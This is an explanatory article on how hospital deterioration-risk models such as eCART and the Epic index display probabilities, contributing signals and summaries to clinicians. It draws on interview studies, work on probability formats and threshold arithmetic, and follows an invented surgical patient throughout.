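# How clinical risk models should explain themselves to clinicians: summaries, contributing signals and probabilities

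## What a clinical risk model shows, and to whom

A clinical risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's chance of a defined event within a stated time. Hospitals run these models on electronic health records to find patients who may have sepsis or may be about to deteriorate, meaning that they worsen quickly enough to raise their short-term risk of death or serious harm. Up to 5% of inpatients deteriorate, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. Abnormal vital signs often appear about a day before a patient is transferred to intensive care or dies, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, but staff sometimes miss them.

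The model produces a number, and the vendor or the hospital decides what to show the clinician. The screen can show the number itself, a short list of the inputs that affected it most, a one-line summary in clinical language, or all three in some order.

In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on the third day after bowel surgery. Over six hours her respiratory rate has risen from 18 to 26 breaths a minute, and she now needs 4 litres of oxygen a minute. Her ward's risk model estimates an 11% chance that she will die or be transferred to intensive care within the next 24 hours. The ward average is 2%.

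### From the record to a probability

Her model closely resembles eCART, a real product of the company AgileMD. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of eCART, which predicts the same event over the same 24-hour window.

Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* reprints the summary that AgileMD gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which cleared the software in June 2024. The software runs a calculation whenever staff document a vital sign for an adult ward patient, and it does not use readings from a bedside monitor until a health professional confirms them. A model like this would not use the invented patient's rate of 26 breaths a minute until someone had entered it.

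The software then assembles 97 inputs, including age, body mass index, vital signs, laboratory results, the time of day, observations by nurses and respiratory therapists, and trends. If an input has no new value, the software carries the last one forward. Blood gas and lactate results count as missing after 24 hours, because doctors tend to order these tests only for patients who are already getting worse. Other models also use the patient's past diagnoses.

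Some of these inputs are not quantities a clinician would write in a note. One of the most important in eCART is the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours. If the invented patient's breathing settled back to 18 overnight, that input would stay at 26 until the following day. The model takes oxygen as the percentage she breathes in, and 4 litres a minute through nasal prongs is roughly 36% by the usual bedside rule. Anyone explaining the number to clinicians therefore has to translate some of the inputs. If a label reads only "respiratory rate", clinicians can't tell whether the value is current or the highest of the past 24 hours.

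eCART computes its output with gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. Its developers trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals. Tree models can learn poorly from rare events, so the developers removed cases without deterioration from the training data until half of the remaining cases ended in it. On real wards, deterioration follows about 1.3% of scores. A model trained on the balanced data therefore gives raw outputs that are far too high for a ward and need to be transformed before they can serve as probabilities. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, warn that the choice of correction can substantially change how a model performs.

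They ask developers to report two properties of the output separately. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who go on to deteriorate above those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen score from before an event is higher than a randomly chosen score from the rest. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. eCART reached 0.828 on live data from 21 hospitals.

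Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every prediction leaves the AUROC unchanged but turns the invented patient's 11% into a falsely reassuring 5.5%. On the same live data, eCART's predictions closely matched the observed rates at low scores but were too low at high ones. Churpek and colleagues report a calibration intercept of 0.36 and a slope of 1.07. If these describe a line on the log-odds scale, as they conventionally do, a predicted risk of 11% corresponded to an observed rate of about 13%. The error is modest, but it falls in the range where alerts occur.

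### From the probability to a reader

The alert threshold is the predicted risk above which the system notifies someone. eCART applies its thresholds to a score from 0 to 100, which AgileMD derives from the predicted probability using specificity, the share of event-free observations that fall below a given score. A score of 93 therefore means that about 93% of the observations with no deterioration afterwards scored lower, not that the patient has a 93% risk. The default threshold for moderate risk is 93, and 9% of scores at or above it preceded a deterioration. The threshold for high risk is 97, and 14.2% of scores at or above it preceded one.

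Each of those two percentages is an average over all scores at or above its threshold. Subtracting one group's counts from the other's, using the figures that Innolitics reprints, gives the counts for scores of at least 93 but below 97. Only 4.4% of these scores preceded a deterioration. A patient whose risk is 11% would very probably score 97 or more, so one screen could show 11 for her and another 97, even though both use the same model. AgileMD's own screen shows the observed odds of deterioration next to the score, along with a red or yellow category.

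Lowering the alert threshold misses fewer patients but causes more needless interruptions. In the retrospective validation, eCART's lower threshold caught 51.8% of the observations that preceded a deterioration, and the higher one caught 38.6%. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* found that the best threshold for the Epic Deterioration Index was still unclear, although hundreds of hospitals had adopted the index. Stanford Hospital chose a score of 65 out of 100. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores at seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven system and calculated that a threshold of 65 on the Epic index would have picked up only 30% of deteriorations there.

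*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford uses its deterioration index, which runs every 15 minutes on 31 clinical measures. When a patient's score reaches 65, the patient's nurse and physician receive an alert with instructions to hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist of possible reasons for the deterioration. According to the study protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a physician team looks after 12 patients on average and up to 20, and its members spend most of the day walking between units and reading the record on mobile devices. Nurses stay on one unit and use a computer on wheels. At four of the Yale campuses, rapid response nurses received alerts by phone. They go to deteriorating patients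 anywhere in the hospital and may never have met the patient an alert concerns.

Clinicians learn different things from the same display. The nurse who counted 26 breaths a minute and typed it in learns nothing from seeing that number on the screen, though she may not know how the patient compares with the rest of the ward. A surgeon's junior two floors away may not know the breathing rate or how the patient compares.

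Gallo and colleagues estimated that, for patients at the threshold, the alert lowered the chance of an escalation (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1. They found no significant difference in deaths. They attribute the reduction to the model, alert and meeting together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the score or its presentation.

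### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

On a ward, an explanation is information given with a prediction about why this patient received this number. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that authors often use "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" interchangeably, and that people want different things from an explanation. Engineers want to see the model's inner workings, for instance to find faults, while clinicians want to know whether the output makes clinical sense.

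Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read the model itself. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from the Royal College of Physicians in London, is a points table for vital signs that a nurse can work out on paper. A respiratory rate of 25 or more adds 3 points and any extra oxygen adds 2, so the invented patient reaches 5, the usual threshold for moderate risk, before anyone checks her pulse, blood pressure or temperature. Six hours earlier, her respiratory rate was 18 and scored 0. The rows of the table give the reasons for her score. The table is also crude, since the current version, NEWS2, leaves out age, frailty and every laboratory result.

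A small regression is readable in much the same way. Logistic regression, the common form for yes-or-no events, adds up the inputs after multiplying each by a fixed weight:

log-odds of the event = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here each x is an input, each b its weight, and b₀ a constant. Anyone can see how much a respiratory rate of 26 adds, but only if they have the list of weights. The Epic index is a regression of this general kind, but *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reported in 2021 that Epic had not made the index's structure or parameters public.

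Even the developers of a gradient-boosted model have no such list. The effect of a respiratory rate of 26 depends on the patient's other 96 values, because they help determine which branches she follows in each tree. Developers can rank the inputs by how much each improves the model overall, and in eCART, respiratory rate, oxygen, systolic blood pressure and heart rate rank near the top. But a ranking for the whole population doesn't explain one patient's result. Churpek and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and call for methods that would help clinicians understand individual cases. Such methods are called post hoc because they are applied to the finished model. They vary or compare its inputs to construct an explanation of the output.

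Unlike a points table, a post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. Abgrall and colleagues describe post hoc methods as inherently prone to approximation, and warn that the features an explanation relies on may differ from those the model used. They add that complex models often bring only a minimal gain in accuracy on structured medical data. If that were true everywhere, hospitals could use readable models and explanation would be less of a problem.

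In the Yale comparison, two closed, proprietary scores were no more accurate than the readable NEWS. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.808 for the Epic index and 0.828 for the Rothman Index. But eCART reached 0.895, and at thresholds that caught about half of the events, 17.3% of its positive scores were true warnings, against 9.5% for NEWS. Readability alone doesn't explain this gap, because eCART also has dozens of inputs that NEWS lacks, and AgileMD is among the study's affiliations. Still, the gap is large enough that many hospitals will prefer the complex model and need something to show beside its score. Zhang and colleagues accept post hoc explanation if developers test whether it stays stable when they repeat the analysis, and they would keep a readable model as the benchmark wherever it predicts about as well.

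### Three displays for one patient

The simplest display for the invented patient is her risk alone, 11%. A clinician who knows that the ward average is 2% can tell that her risk is more than five times the usual level, and can decide to see her before someone at 3%. The number doesn't show what has changed since the morning, or whether the problem is in her lungs, her heart or a leak where the surgeon joined her bowel.

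A bar chart of attributions partly shows how the model reached a prediction. A feature attribution method divides one prediction among the inputs, giving each a positive or negative number. SHAP, the most widely used family of these methods, is based on game theory. On the patient's chart, respiratory rate has the longest bar, followed by oxygen and then age. These raise her predicted risk, while her steady blood pressure lowers it. Inputs that rank high on such a chart are called contributing signals. Together, the bars add up to the difference between her prediction and a baseline, which here is the ward average. The bars describe the model's arithmetic, so they would look the same whether pneumonia or a leaking bowel had made her breathe faster.

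The remaining display shows the sentence "Breathing is worsening" above two values, "respiratory rate 18 to 26 in six hours" and "now on 4 litres of oxygen". The reader has to click to see the 11%. This is close to what a colleague would say at handover, and a nurse can check both values at the bedside in a minute. But the sentence could be true of the patient even if most of her extra risk, as the model computed it, came from her blood tests. A reader who never clicks also can't tell whether her risk is 11% or 40%.

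The number, the bars or the sentence would each pass for an explanation if a nurse asked why the alert had gone off. The number gives the probability of the event, the bars show which inputs moved the model's output away from the baseline, and the sentence describes what has changed in the patient. All three can be correct at once, and a clinician who wants one of these may not notice that the screen shows another.

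## The questions clinicians ask of a risk alert

An explanation answers a question, so a hospital choosing a display needs to know what its clinicians ask when an alert arrives. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) started from this idea in *Questioning the AI*. They listed the available methods for explaining machine-learning models, identified the questions each method could answer, and used the resulting "question bank" in interviews with 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. Its nine categories include why a case received its prediction, what would happen if an input were different, and how well the model performs. Of the 170 user questions raised in the interviews, 124 fitted one of the categories.

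Liao and colleagues match a list of contributing signals to only one of the nine questions: why this case received this prediction. A designer of a clinical decision-support tool told them that doctors dislike hearing how a system reached its answer and need help with "everything that happens around that decision". In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues later built a full design process on user questions and tried it on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

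The IBM designers reported what users had asked them, while other researchers went to clinicians directly. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, held focus groups in Pittsburgh with 21 nurses and physicians from children's intensive care, who criticized five mock-up displays for a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital. Two studies from 2026 used prototypes of early-warning tools. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Haas, Högemann and Thomas, in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15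 cardiovascular staff in Germany.

### What clinicians want to know

When an alert concerns a patient who looks well, clinicians ask whether she is really getting worse. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked their participants to imagine an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected. The participants wanted to see which inputs led to the prediction so they could compare them with their own judgment. Clinicians in Pittsburgh also wanted to check whether a reading meant what it seemed to mean. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, is usually alarming, but a sedated and paralysed patient will score low anyway. Clinicians would worry less about a high predicted risk based on such a score once they knew the patient was sedated.

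Clinicians also ask what has changed. Barda and colleagues heard that a patient whose predicted risk had been high for several days might be less of a concern than one whose risk was lower but had just risen. Ten of the 14 Australian clinicians asked for information they could act on, such as physiological trends, instead of isolated routine measurements. One German cardiologist said a risk of 83% meant little by itself, but a tenfold rise would prompt an immediate call to the patient.

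A list of contributing signals shows how a patient is changing only if the model's inputs include trends and their labels are readable. One input in the Pittsburgh model was "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning that creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen more than 0.35 above its lowest value. Clinicians also wanted to see the size of the rise, the current value and the lowest value.

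Clinicians also ask what to do about an alert. The nurses in Pittsburgh wanted to hear about important changes and to get information that would help them intervene or justify asking a physician to come. Physicians wanted help deciding whom to see first and assessing each patient's state. The nurses tended to prefer a simple, fixed display, while the physicians preferred one they could explore. The invented patient's nurse can repeat "respiratory rate 18 to 26 in six hours" when she phones the surgeon's junior.

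Some accurate information doesn't help answer this question. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of age, which is not worth highlighting if staff would treat patients the same way regardless of age. A senior nurse in Australia made a similar point about length of stay, since clinicians already know that long stays bring more complications. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) also use the length-of-stay example in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, which presents a 14-item checklist for evaluating and reporting explanations. Clinicians using the checklist rate an explanation's relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales. Its developers recommend that dashboards display only highly relevant, actionable variables, with the others available as optional context. Several of them also conducted the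 Australian interviews, which informed the checklist, so it doesn't independently confirm what those clinicians said.

If the hospital follows that recommendation and removes age from the invented patient's bar chart, the chart becomes more useful for deciding what to do. But it also becomes a less complete account of the score, because the remaining bars no longer add up to the full difference from the baseline.

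Developers may overlook how much this practical question matters to clinicians. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians emphasized how to use and act on the output in their existing work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and setting, which is consistent with the difference between nurses and physicians in Pittsburgh.

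A clinician who asks how sure the system is may want to know how likely the outcome is, or how far to trust that estimate. The invented patient's 11% gives the likelihood but not its reliability, which may be in doubt if, for instance, several of her blood results are missing. Participants in Toronto wanted a certainty score beside the prediction, and suggested that the system could show predictions only when certainty was very high. Six of the Australian clinicians asked to see the level of certainty or the potential for bias. But one of the IBM designers thought a figure such as "67% confidence" was hard to use, because people usually express doubt through their choice of words.

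Clinicians also want to know whether the system works for patients like this one. Those in Toronto accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, as long as they knew its limitations, such as having no access to a patient's history. An Australian doctor said that proof from a similar hospital with similar electronic systems would build trust faster. Answering this question requires results from other patients, which the bars showing the current patient's contributing signals don't include. Designers interviewed by Liao and colleagues said that users ask about a model's data mostly when they start using a product, and less often from case to case. A hospital can therefore answer much of this question in training, and add a warning to the alert only when a patient falls outside the group on which the developers tested the model.

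### Three meanings of "why"

A clinician who asks "why?" after an alert may be asking about the model, the illness or the treatment.

A clinician who asks why the model gave this score is asking about a calculation. The invented patient's bar chart can explain that calculation if the attribution is faithful, meaning that it accurately shows what the model computed.

A clinician who asks why the patient is ill is asking for a diagnosis. The patient may have pneumonia, a clot in the lung or a leaking bowel, but the deterioration model doesn't calculate the probability of any of these. A junior nurse in the Australian study wanted the system to report a likely sepsis trigger instead of flagging a temperature or heart rate. That would require a model or rule for sepsis, because renaming the bars on a deterioration chart would not produce a diagnosis.

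When clinicians ask what would change the outcome, they are asking about treatment. Counterfactual explanations identify small changes to the inputs that would change the model's prediction, but those changes may not help the patient. If someone turned off the invented patient's oxygen, that input would drop from about 36% to the 21% in ordinary air. Her predicted risk would probably fall until someone entered a new oxygen saturation, even though she would be in more danger than before. Brankovic and colleagues write that explanations with neither a causal basis nor strong empirical evidence cannot guide the choice of an intervention, and that developers should state this explicitly.

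People move easily from one meaning to another because in ordinary life the reason for a problem often suggests the remedy. A designer of a supply-chain tool told Liao and colleagues that users need to know why a delivery will be late to decide what to do next. They can do nothing about a delay caused by weather, but a quick phone call may solve a smaller problem. A clinician who reasons this way will take "respiratory rate" on a bar chart as a statement about the patient's illness.

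The table matches the questions to the information that can answer them.

| Clinician's question | What can answer it | Can a feature attribution answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this patient really getting worse? | Trend in predicted risk and vital signs, checked at the bedside | **No.** It can only suggest what to check |
| What changed? | One-line summary with earlier and current values and times | Partly, if the model has trends among its inputs |
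| Whom should I see first? | Probability, with the ward average beside it | **No** |
| Why did the model give this score? | Feature attribution, or the model itself if a person can read it | Yes, if it is faithful |
| Why is the patient ill? | Examination, tests and a checklist of possible causes | **No** |
| What should I do, and what would change the outcome? | Treatment protocol based on evidence about causes | **No** |
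| How sure is the system? | Calibrated probability, with a range or a note of missing data | **No** |
| Does it work for patients like this one? | Test results for similar patients and hospitals | **No** |

A probability, a list of signals and a one-line summary leave several questions in the table unanswered. The diagnosis and the treatment have to come from clinicians and from whatever protocol the hospital attaches to the alert, such as Stanford's checklist.

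### Two explanations for one correct alert

Rahman and colleagues also examined what clinicians do when the reason for a score is in doubt. Explanation methods can identify different signals for the same prediction because they define a signal's contribution differently. The researchers used a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score, and filled it with real patient data from a Queensland hospital. One screen listed the patients at risk and their vital signs over the past 24 hours. Another showed the three main factors behind a patient's prediction according to one explanation method, then according to a second.

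Participants saw two cases. In one, Method 1's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but Method 2's three factors didn't include it. In the other, both methods included the vital sign that had set off the alarm but ranked it differently. The prediction of deterioration was correct for both patients.

According to the study, participants did not mind the discrepancies as long as the alerts were accurate. It gives no count for this overall reaction, but six participants said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong. However, three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one of them, a senior doctor, said information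 out of context could leave a clinician less certain than before.

This tolerance makes sense if the explanation only has to bring someone to the bedside. Brankovic and colleagues point out that respiratory rate and oxygen flow both indicate a breathing problem, so methods that rank them differently may still lead to the same examination. But if one method pointed to the invented patient's breathing and the other to her potassium, staff might check different things first.

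The participants had little besides their own view of the patient to help them decide which list to believe. Seven of them wanted explanations that fitted how they already thought about the case, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred Method 2 because it "fits with my ground truth". They were judging plausibility, or how well an explanation matches what clinicians already believe. A plausible list can still be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports what the model relied on. The researchers' test of whether a method named the vital sign that set off the alarm doesn't measure faithfulness directly either, because the model may have predicted the alarm from other inputs. A faithful explanation would then have named those inputs.

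The exercise included no false alarms, so it can't show whether clinicians would notice a wrong prediction that came with convincing factors. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have seen how often its alerts are right. Eleven participants connected trust with this repeated experience. But none of them had used an AI-driven decision-support tool, and three still worked with paper charts, so they were predicting how their trust would develop.

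### Whether clinicians ask for what helps them

The explanations clinicians ask for may not improve their decisions. The German interviews give the most direct reason for concern. Haas and colleagues studied a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. They showed the 15 participants three explanations of a single patient's result: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactual cases, and a short rule that used two blood values to place the risk between 67% and 100%.

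Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the bar chart first. They liked its layout and quick overview, and ten said that it agreed with their own assessment. One cardiologist had already expected the most important input to be NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. These are reasons to like and believe a chart, but they don't show that it would improve anyone's decisions. Ten participants also criticized the two-value rule as too simple or as adding little to what they knew, although agreement with prior knowledge had counted in the chart's favour.

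Some participants also misread the explanations. Six at first mistook the three counterfactual cases for successive measurements, even though the researchers had briefly introduced each explanation. One cardiologist thought the table showed which treatments to pursue. Another cardiologist warned that such a reading might lead someone to order an inappropriate transfusion, because raising haemoglobin lowered the predicted risk. Another participant noted that doctors can't directly influence NT-proBNP. One cardiologist would also have taken the popular bar chart into account when choosing drug doses.

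The Toronto interviews have a different weakness. The interviewers asked whether seeing the top measurements behind a prediction would be useful, and whether knowing the model's confidence would make a difference. It was easy to say yes to more information because participants were discussing an imagined tool and didn't have to find time to read it during a shift. Most of them also already knew about clinical machine learning. They saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, which an explanation can do without improving the decision.

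The objection is stronger against the formats clinicians prefer than against the questions they ask. Their questions draw on knowledge of the work that a developer is unlikely to have, such as how sedation affects a coma score or why a nurse needs grounds to call a physician. Clinicians in Toronto, Pittsburgh, Australia and Germany also wanted to see change over time, even though their tools predicted different events. That agreement is more persuasive than any count from a single small study, but all four groups worked in intensive care, emergency or cardiovascular medicine. None of the studies recruited staff from a general surgical ward like the invented patient's.

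A hospital can therefore take its list of questions from interviews like these, but it shouldn't choose between a bar chart and a sentence by asking clinicians which one they like. It can show them each display and ask them to explain in their own words what it means for the patient. The German researchers discovered the confusion over the counterfactual table this way, and a preference ranking alone would not have revealed it. Only an experiment that measures clinicians' decisions can show whether a display they read correctly also improves those decisions.

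## How clinicians read a probability

The 11% on the invented patient's screen describes a group of patients. If the model is well calibrated, about 11 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 11% will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Nobody can tell from the number whether she will be one of them. Clinicians also need to know the event and the time window, because an 11% risk of dying before she goes home would mean something very different.

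### Misreadings of 11%

Almost no patient on an ordinary ward has a predicted risk near 100%, so a clinician who compares 11% with 100% may mistake it for a low risk. Even at or above eCART's high-risk threshold, only 14.2% of scores preceded a deterioration. A nurse who waited for a predicted risk above 50% would rarely act on the model.

Someone else may read 11% as a measure of how ill the patient is. Hospital staff know scores such as NEWS, which rises as vital signs become more abnormal. But a predicted risk also depends on inputs such as age. A frail man of 88 with nearly normal vital signs could have the same 11% as the invented patient, who is breathing 26 times a minute. Scores out of 100, such as eCART's and Epic's, add to the confusion because they look like percentages.

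The 11% is an estimate of the patient's risk of deteriorating, so a patient who stays well doesn't prove it wrong. Clinicians may also read it as the chance that the alert is correct, and conclude that the system is wrong 89 times out of 100. That arithmetic holds if "correct" means that the patient deteriorates, but some of the 89 will stay well because staff reached them in time.

The evidence for these misreadings is indirect. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that use a deterioration score from 0 to 8 and above. The doctors found such scores arbitrary and preferred the probability of a future event that would require a response. The nurses were less enthusiastic about probabilities and cared more about what to do at each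 score. One senior nurse thought that few clinicians, least of all beginners, think in probabilities.

### Clinicians' own estimates

Clinicians' own probability estimates are often far too high. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, mostly physicians and about half of them still in training. Each read short cases and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one.

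For a 35-year-old smoker with fever, cough and worsening breathlessness, practitioners' median estimate of the probability of pneumonia before any X-ray was 80%, while the research evidence supported 25% to 42%. After a negative X-ray, their median estimate was still 50%, while the evidence supported 10% to 19%, and 72.5% of them would have prescribed antibiotics. For a 45-year-old woman with a positive mammogram but no symptoms or special risk factors, their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer was 50%, while the evidence supported 3% to 9%.

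The survey also included a question that supplied all the numbers. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease was 95%. Counting people shows that the right answer is about 2%. Among 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so the chance is 1 in 51. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same answer of 95% from 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who also overestimated the risk in all six of its clinical cases.

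Morgan and colleagues calculated how much each practitioner changed their probability estimate after a test result. These changes were often reasonable for chest X-rays and urine cultures. Much of the error came from the estimate made before any test. This is a reason to show clinicians a number, because a calibrated model supplies the starting estimate they tend to get wrong.

The survey also suggests how clinicians might misread a probability. A physician who puts the chance of pneumonia at 80% in a likely case, and at 50% after a clear X-ray, may well see 11% as hardly any risk. The survey can't confirm this, because its participants estimated probabilities themselves and didn't interpret any from a model. One participant commented that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine".

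### Five ways to write the same risk

A hospital can express the invented patient's risk in several ways, each of which leaves something for the reader to supply.

| Format | What the screen might show | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 11% risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | How this compares with other patients |
| Frequency | Of 100 patients with her predicted risk, 11 die or go to intensive care within 24 hours | How this compares with other patients |
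| Multiple | 5.5 times the ward average | The ward average |
| Coloured band | Red | The event, the time window and the size of the risk |
| Verbal label | High risk | The size of the risk, and what counts as high |

The choice between a percentage and a frequency matters less than whether the wording is complete. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, accepts both "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" and the same sentence with "10%". It objects to "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because this doesn't specify which group of people the 10% refers to. A bare "11%" on a ward screen omits the group, the event and the time period.

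Frequencies have a strong reputation in medicine because they help doctors calculate the probability of disease from a test result, which is a harder task than reading a stated probability. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists in which only 21% could work out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram from the usual conditional probabilities. After training to convert those probabilities into natural frequencies, meaning counts of people like those in the 1-in-51 calculation, 87% could do it. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, a large randomised trial, found that doctors given natural frequencies calculated the probability of disease correctly more often than those given the test's characteristics, and were also more likely to choose active treatment.

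In both studies, the doctors had to combine how common a disease was with how accurate a test was. A risk model does the combining before it displays 11%, so clinicians have no such calculation that "11 in 100" could simplify. That wording may still help them picture the 89 patients who stay well, but we can't use the size of the gynaecologists' improvement to predict how much it would help on a ward.

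The multiple of the ward average corrects the impression that 11% is low, but it can mislead on its own. A patient whose risk is 1.1% on a ward that averages 0.2% is also at 5.5 times the average. If the invented patient moved to a ward for sicker people, where the average was 6%, her multiple would fall below 2 although nothing about her had changed. Similarly, most clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of clinicians' strategies to communicate risks to patients* avoided relative risks when they described a change in risk, because a patient can easily misjudge the size of the change without the reference value. Writing "11%, ward average 2%" gives the same comparison and includes the reference value.

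Coloured bands are quick to scan, but they group together patients with different probabilities. Under eCART's default thresholds, the invented patient would very probably be red, and so would someone at 40%. A band can even hide a change in the event being predicted. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes a tool for emergency departments that gave patients with possible COVID-19 a risk level from 1 to 10. Levels 1 to 6 reflected the risk of needing inpatient care within 72 hours, and levels 8 to 10 the risk of needing critical care within 24 hours. Either risk could put a patient at level 7. The screen also showed both risks as low, moderate or high, with links to an explanation of the thresholds. Someone who remembered only the level could easily have thought an 8 meant a slightly higher risk of the same event as a 6.

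Words are even vaguer than numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret words for probability. The average probability people assigned to "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and the average for "common" ranged from 34% to 71%. The invented patient's 11% falls within the range for "rare", yet ward staff would sensibly call her high risk because they compare her with their other patients. In 10 of 12 samples, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten randomised trials of written information about side effects and found that consumers perceived the same risks as higher when they were described in words rather than numbers. Clinicians may interpret the terms more consistently than the public does, but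 a label such as "high risk" still needs its number beside it.

### When 11% is high enough to act

Whether 11% calls for action depends on what the action costs and what it achieves. Suppose the action is a bedside visit by a nurse and a physician. If the patient would otherwise deteriorate, the visit is needed and brings a benefit B, after subtracting the cost of the visit itself. If she would have stayed well anyway, the visit is needless and has a cost C in staff time, unnecessary tests and lost sleep. With p as her probability of deterioration, the expected gain is:

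expected gain = p × B − (1 − p) × C

The visit is worthwhile when this gain is above zero. Setting it to exactly zero gives p × B = (1 − p) × C, and solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = C / (C + B)

The threshold is the harm of a needless action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a needed action. At a threshold of 10%, the harm is one tenth of the sum, so the benefit is nine times the harm. A hospital that sends someone to every patient above 10%, and to nobody below, is acting as if the benefit of a needed visit were nine times the harm of a needless one.

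If a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a needed visit as 9 units of benefit, then for 100 patients at 11% risk, the 11 needed visits bring 99 units of benefit and the 89 needless ones do 89 units of harm. The net benefit is 10 units, so the invented patient is just above the threshold for a visit.

Other actions have different thresholds. Repeating her observations in half an hour takes little effort, and if the benefit of a needed repeat is 49 times the harm of a needless one, it makes sense at a risk of 2%. Moving her to intensive care as a precaution takes a bed from someone else. If the benefit of a needed move is only three times the harm of a needless one, the threshold is 25%. At 11%, she should have her observations repeated and receive a visit, but stay on the ward. A clinician who sees the probability can make all three decisions, whereas an alert that only goes off or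 stays silent uses a single threshold.

The same formula can show the trade-off implied by an existing threshold. The eCART software marks scores from 93 up to 97 as moderate risk, and 4.4% of these scores preceded a deterioration. If a hospital responds to them as it does to higher scores, it is assuming that one needed response justifies about 22 needless ones. That may be reasonable if the response is a phone call, but not if it is an urgent visit by a physician.

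People who choose a threshold need to see both false alarms and missed events. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* recommends giving them the predictive values, such as the share of alerts that precede a real event, and how common the event is. For eCART's high-risk threshold, this would be "of 100 alerts, about 14 precede a deterioration and 86 do not", with the background rate of 1.3%.

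The formula treats the burden of a needless visit as fixed, but staff who answer many needless alerts may respond more slowly to the next one. The larger hospital that Blythe and colleagues studied had about 150,000 deterioration alerts a year, or roughly 410 a day, and its clinicians often mentioned alert fatigue. The formula also assumes that every patient benefits equally from a visit. A patient who has decided against intensive care would benefit differently from the invented patient, and a single alert threshold for the whole ward can't reflect that.

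### When the number is wrong

The decision to visit the invented patient is right only if the 11% prediction is accurate for her hospital. Suppose the hospital checks its records and finds that only 5% of local patients with a predicted risk of 11% deteriorate. Because a transfer to intensive care counts as an event, this could happen if the hospital has few intensive care beds and transfers fewer patients than the hospitals where the developers trained the model. Among 100 such patients, the 5 needed visits bring 45 units of benefit and the 95 needless ones take away 95, for a net loss of 50 units. Her risk is then well below the 10% threshold, so the visit is not worthwhile.

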